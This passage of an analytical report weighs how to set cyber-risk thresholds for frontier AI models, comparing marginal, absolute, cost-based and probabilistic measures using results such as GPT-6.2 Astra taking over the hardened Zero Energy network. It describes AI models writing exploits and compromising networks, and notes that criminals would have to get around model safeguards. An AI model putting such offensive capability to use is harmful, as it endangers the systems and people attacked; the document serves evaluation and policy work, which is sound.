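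The evidence mostly concerns the first condition. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test. Because OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it turned unknown flaws in both into working attacks.

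An attack planner can't do any of this, so the rating doesn't depend on how one would have performed. The breadth of the evidence does matter, because the threshold requires success against "many" systems and the examples OpenAI describes are one browser and one operating system. OpenAI repeated the broader claim in its *Safety overview* (2026) when it released the model two days later. The results also reflect the access OpenAI gives to approved defenders, not ordinary customers.

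This reasoning is about GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the same rating, and AISI regards Zero Energy as support for rating both models Critical. Zero Energy is relevant to the second condition because the models received only an objective and the network was hardened. However, they started with something close to a foothold, so the test covered less than a whole attack. It is also unclear whether their strategies were novel in OpenAI's sense. A newer model that gets through the same network in less time and at lower cost probably belongs at the same level as its predecessor, but this is an inference from its performance, and OpenAI may have relied on other evidence to rate GPT-6.2 Astra.

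In August, OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The September assessment still used the two conditions from the 2025 version.

### Only the added risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) make the case for counting only added risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They define marginal risk as the risk that openly released models add beyond closed models and existing technology, such as web search. Anybody who claims that a model is dangerous should therefore establish what attackers could do before and how well existing defences cope, and then show evidence of a difference. In symbols, if $R$ is the expected harm,

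$$\text{marginal risk} = R(\text{with the model}) - R(\text{with existing tools only}).$$

There is a good case for this view. Safeguards also hinder defenders, as OpenAI acknowledged when it said that Astra's safeguards would initially cause more friction than it ultimately intended. If an attacker could achieve the same result with a free planner, the safeguards would hinder defenders without stopping the attacker.

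However, an attacker may be unable to use a tool that exists. Parts of Bounty Hunter and ADAPT are not public, so an evaluator who subtracted those planners' full results from a model's would subtract abilities that most attackers don't have. A planner is also useless to a novice who can't stock its library.

The second term in the equation should therefore be what a particular kind of attacker could achieve with existing tools, counting the time needed to prepare them. This might be close to the planner's published result for an expert team and close to zero for a novice. Amazon's threshold partly accounts for this difference by specifying a moderately skilled attacker with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber work.

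### Absolute capability

Someone who favours an absolute limit can accept that every step of an attack is old. Scanners, exploit collections and planners have existed for years, but attackers needed skilled people to connect them. If a language model connects them for $168, many more people can afford the attack, and the victim loses just as much whether or not the method is new. OpenAI similarly defines severe harm by its scale, as thousands of people killed or gravely injured or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, without considering how original the attack was.

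Timing is another reason to base a threshold on absolute results. The trial by Aguirre and colleagues tested people using models from 2025, and by April 2026 an agent could solve all of the trial's challenges. A developer can test a new model on a cyber range within days, but if it waits for a proper uplift study, it may get the answer after it has released the next model.

With this approach, the score means little until somebody defines the target. Bounty Hunter took control of three Windows machines from end to end, but their settings were deliberately weak. A threshold without a comparison relies entirely on words such as "hardened" to define the target, and the Frontier Model Forum found limited agreement on what counts as best practice in security. Meta is more specific than most, giving full patching and multi-factor authentication as examples of best practice.

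Before testing a model, the evaluator could run existing planners and scanners on the network to check whether it is hardened. If they reach the goal, the network is too easy to count as hardened, and a model's success on it should not trigger a severe-harm threshold. If they fail, the model's result counts in full. The planner's score is not subtracted from the model's, because the planners are used only to check the target. This test also gives "hardened" a meaning that other evaluators can check.

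One objection is that a poor planner would lead the evaluator to certify almost any network as hard. Caldera often attacked its own machine, and based on its results, all ten of the MHBench networks it was tested on would have counted as hard. The evaluator would need several tools and would first have to show that each works on an easier network.

### What an attack costs

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a measure somewhere between the two. They break attacks into stages, identify those that are expensive for attackers, and ask how far AI lowers the cost of each. The risk modelling in the company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) similarly considers how much a model cuts the cost of high-impact attacks.

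A simple formula shows why the choice of stage matters. Suppose that a stage makes up a share $s$ of an attack's total cost, and that a new tool makes this stage $k$ times cheaper. Then

$$\frac{\text{new cost}}{\text{old cost}} = (1 - s) + \frac{s}{k}.$$

Suppose that choosing the order of the steps accounts for 5% of an attacker's costs, while exploring the network, running the tools and interpreting their output account for 80%. A perfect planner that made the ordering free would still leave 95% of the costs. An agent that did those other three tasks at a tenth of the cost would cut the total to 20% + 8% = 28% of what it was. These shares are invented, but they would explain how planners could be good at planning for twenty years without making intrusions much cheaper.

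Cost also captures changes that a success rate misses, such as the cheaper but familiar attacks that the NCSC described, but it is harder to measure than it looks. The $168 median for GPT-6.2 Astra covers only the model's use during the run. It would buy 2.8 hours from a professional at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used, but nobody has reported how long professionals would need for Zero Energy. AISI had also switched off the safeguards, so the $168 does not include the cost to a criminal of getting around them, risking the loss of the account, or using a weaker model with downloadable weights.

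Some attackers hardly care about money. A state agency may be short of specialists with rare skills, and a model that replaces one of them could help it more than a model that halves the cost of routine work. A cost threshold would need to account for scarce skills separately, which would make it more like an uplift threshold.

### Explicit probabilities

In January 2026, researchers proposed modelling the risk as a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain events connected by arrows. The probability of each event depends on the events whose arrows lead into it. An attacker has to choose a target, break into its computer network, move through it and do damage. The model multiplies the probabilities along each route and adds up the harm. It resembles the attack graph that Phillips and Swiler proposed in 1998, but also includes the attacker's intentions and the victim's losses.

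Suppose that criminals make $N$ attempts a year on hardened companies. Each attempt gains a foothold with probability $f$, a foothold leads to control with probability $g$, and each success costs the victim $L$ on average. The expected annual harm is

$$N \times f \times g \times L.$$

Suppose $N$ is 200, $f$ is 10% and $L$ is $5 million, all invented figures. GPT-6.2 Astra got through Zero Energy, which is one hardened network. As a sample of hardened networks, one success in one trial is compatible with any $g$ from 2.5% to 100%, so the expected harm could be anywhere from $2.5 million to $100 million. Because of the router fault, the test also gave almost no information about $f$. If $f$ could be anywhere from 2% to 20%, the range widens to $0.5 million to $200 million.

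A range that wide is a poor basis for a threshold, but it can help analysts choose what to test next. Testing ten different hardened networks from the outside would narrow the range a lot, while running GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy another hundred times would barely narrow it. An analyst can also use the model to easily compare a planner with a language model by changing only $f$ and $g$.

The usual objection to these risk models is that they make guesses look precise. Phillips and Swiler distrusted their own probabilities, even though these described only technical steps, and estimates of criminals' intentions are even less reliable. The Frontier Model Forum also considers risk thresholds hard to apply reliably, which is partly why most developers chose capability thresholds. A developer that wants to release a model could pick inputs at the favourable end of each range without any one of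 them looking unreasonable, although outsiders could at least see which inputs it picked. Explicit probabilities seem better suited to deciding what to test next than to triggering safeguards.

### The moving baseline

Unless somebody excludes them, last year's language models come to count as "existing tools", and every new model can then look like a small addition to what was already available.

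AISI's estimates show how this happens. If time horizons went on doubling every 4.7 months and models with downloadable weights stayed four to six months behind, a leading model's time horizon would always be between

$$2^{4/4.7} \approx 1.8 \quad \text{and} \quad 2^{6/4.7} \approx 2.4$$

times that of the best downloadable model. Over two years, both would grow about 34-fold. A developer that compared each release with downloadable models would report roughly the same modest advantage every time, even as the tasks within reach grew from minutes to many hours. (The leading models have since exceeded this trend, so the real growth may have been faster.)

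Comparing each model with its predecessor causes a similar problem, and small samples make it worse. Suppose three successive models solve a range in 3, 6 and 9 of 10 attempts. Fisher's exact test gives a 37% chance that luck alone would produce a gap at least as wide as the one between the first and second models, and a 30% chance for the second and third. Neither step would cause much concern, but the chance is only about 2% for the first and third.

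Several current policies allow a moving baseline, mostly when the developer decides what to do about a risk. Google DeepMind measures uplift against a world without generative AI, which does not move in this way. But when it decides whether to release a model that has reached the critical level, it can consider what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it regards the added risk from its own release as probably low. METR's template, following the EU Code, requires strong protection against theft only for models at least as capable as some model that anybody can download. It also relaxes some duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

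There is a sensible argument for comparing a model with those already available. If criminals can download an equally capable model, keeping another one off the market will prevent little harm. Guarding a model's weights will also prevent little harm if thieves could get something better for free. A developer is deciding what to do with its own model, and this comparison shows what that decision will change.

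This reasoning causes problems when everybody uses it. If two companies have equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that its release adds little risk because the other's model is available, and the public ends up facing both. The total risk rises, but no single release appears to account for the increase.

Anthropic's current policy shows how a developer can use the argument without hiding its consequences. Anthropic used to commit to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this commitment in February because it thought that pausing alone could leave the least careful developers to set the pace. It now promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit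 Trust must also approve the analysis. These promises about disclosure and procedure don't limit the total risk, but they make it harder for a developer to describe a large accumulated risk as a small one.

### Fixing the date

The obvious remedy is to choose a date and compare every later model with what existed then. OpenAI's 2021 clause does this, as does Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which is based on what a team would need in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With a fixed date, small steps add up, so the third model in the earlier example stands out.

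A 2021 baseline includes commercial planners such as Core Impact but no capable language model, while a 2023 baseline also includes GPT-4, which could exploit most of the publicly known vulnerabilities that Fang and colleagues described to it. The 2021 baseline is better for judging whether language models have changed what attackers can do, because it predates any such change.

People are awkward to use as a baseline for a past date. Anybody recruited for a trial today has probably used AI at work, and attackers trained only on the methods of 2021 will be hard to find. A planner is much easier to preserve, because an evaluator can store the program, its action library and its settings, and run exactly the same attacker five years later.

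A planner from 2021 would do badly on a network from 2026 simply because its library would contain none of the flaws disclosed in between, while any human attacker or security company would have kept up to date. A fair dated baseline should freeze the planner's methods but keep adding routine entries for newly published flaws. The cut-off would be easy to choose for Zero Energy. Its systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, so the planner could have entries for every flaw public by then.

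The people who add these entries would need to work without a language model, or at least record where they used one. Otherwise the baseline will gradually include the same capability it is used to judge. This will get harder as security companies hand such work over to models.

Fixed baselines also stop being informative once every serious model beats them. OpenAI's framework addresses this with more than one level. When a baseline's date needs to change, the evaluator should report results against both the old and the new baseline for at least one round of models, as statisticians do when they change the base year of a price index. Readers can then see how much of an apparent slowdown comes from the new date.

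### A comparison for each question

A threshold usually combines several claims, and each calls for its own evidence.

| Claim | Comparison | What the evaluator must keep equal |
|---|---|---|
| The model plans better than search does | A planner | Information, available actions and goal |
| The model automates work that software could not | A complete tool without a language model | Starting position, time limit and counted preparation |
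| The model makes people more capable | People with and without the model | Skill, time and access to ordinary tools, planners included |
| The model could help cause severe harm | None, since the result itself counts | A well-defined target, ideally with defenders |

The planner in the first row can be artificial, even requiring a perfect record of the network that no real attacker would have, because its purpose is to isolate one skill. A model that performs worse than this planner could still be dangerous. In the second row, the tool has to do its own scanning and interpret its own results, so a planner that only prints a list of steps would not qualify.

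The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing whether a model performs certain tasks "significantly better than other available baseline resources". These tasks include planning attacks, finding unknown flaws, writing malware and attacking hardened targets without human help. A planner is a natural baseline for only some of them. It can order the steps of an attack, but it is useless for finding unknown flaws, where the conventional baseline would be a program that automatically searches software for them.

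In the second condition of OpenAI's Critical threshold, "hardened targets" requires an absolute result on a well-defined network, and "novel strategies" requires a comparison with what existing software and attackers could do. The first condition also requires an absolute result, but on software rather than a network. Google DeepMind's threshold is about uplift, so it requires evidence about people, and the control group should have every conventional tool that an attacker could realistically use.

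A threshold for severe harm should rest first on the model's absolute result. A developer can get that result quickly, and the harm is no smaller if a planner could also have caused it. Comparisons with planners and people are more useful for choosing what to do next. Controls on the model can delay the attack if only the model can carry it out, but if ordinary software can do the same, limiting access to the model will achieve little and defenders should fix the networks. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to combine several evaluations before deciding that a model has crossed a threshold, and these comparisons measure different enough things to be worth combining.

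This order will produce some false alarms. A developer might add safeguards against an attack and later find that a free tool can carry it out. In the meantime, the safeguards would make defenders' work harder. But the developer can remove safeguards later, whereas it can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

### MHBench and Zero Energy under each comparison

Little of this evidence exists, even for the two best-documented network tests. "Open" means that nobody seems to have published a result for that comparison.

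| Comparison | MHBench | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with equal information | Open | Open |
| Complete tool without a language model | Caldera made no substantial progress on 10 networks | Open |
| People with and without the model | Open | Open |
| Another language model | Opus 4.6 took 67 of 164 flags, alias2-mini none | Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, GPT-5.6 Sol never |
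| Attacker's cost | At most about $15 a trial, with no human price | Median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, with no human price |
| Absolute result | Incalmo succeeded on 37 of 40 networks | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs |
| Probability of severe harm | Open | Open |

A supporter of the marginal view should conclude that the MHBench results don't show an added risk. Caldera's failure doesn't establish one, because Caldera was a poor fit for the task and Incalmo had tools prepared with some of the networks in mind. The absolute result is no more alarming, because the networks contained published flaws and nobody defended them. They would hardly count as protected targets under OpenAI's or Meta's wording. Amazon's threshold concerns new vulnerabilities, which MHBench doesn't test.

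The fifteen dollars listed for MHBench is very little for an intrusion into a network of 22 to 50 machines. But it leaves out the researchers' work on Incalmo's tools, and a planner using those tools would have no token costs. We cannot tell whether the language model saves an attacker anything there without a run that replaces it with a search rule, and that run is missing.

Almost every position leads to a different conclusion about Zero Energy. In absolute terms it is serious evidence, since a model that starts from a foothold can take over a small hardened network that nobody is watching. That justifies treating the second part of OpenAI's Critical threshold as possibly met and adding safeguards while the doubts about the foothold and the defenders remain. The marginal view doesn't yet support a verdict, because both relevant conventional comparisons are missing. The price is low by any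 standard, but there is no figure for the same job done by people. The probabilistic model gives the very wide range worked out above.

Suppose AISI ran a complete planning tool on Zero Energy, with a library frozen before anyone building or running the tool saw the network, and the tool reached the research group every time. The Astra models' result would no longer be evidence of a new capability, and the marginal risk from expert attackers using them would fall. But the estimate of overall risk would rise, because the test would show that conventional software could already get through a network that experts had hardened. An official who looked only at marginal risk would be reassured even though the estimate of overall risk had risen.

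If the tool instead mapped most of the network and then failed because it lacked a step that the models had invented, that would be evidence that the models meet the "novel" part of OpenAI's threshold. Controls on who can use the models would then be more useful, at least until somebody added the missing step to a public tool.
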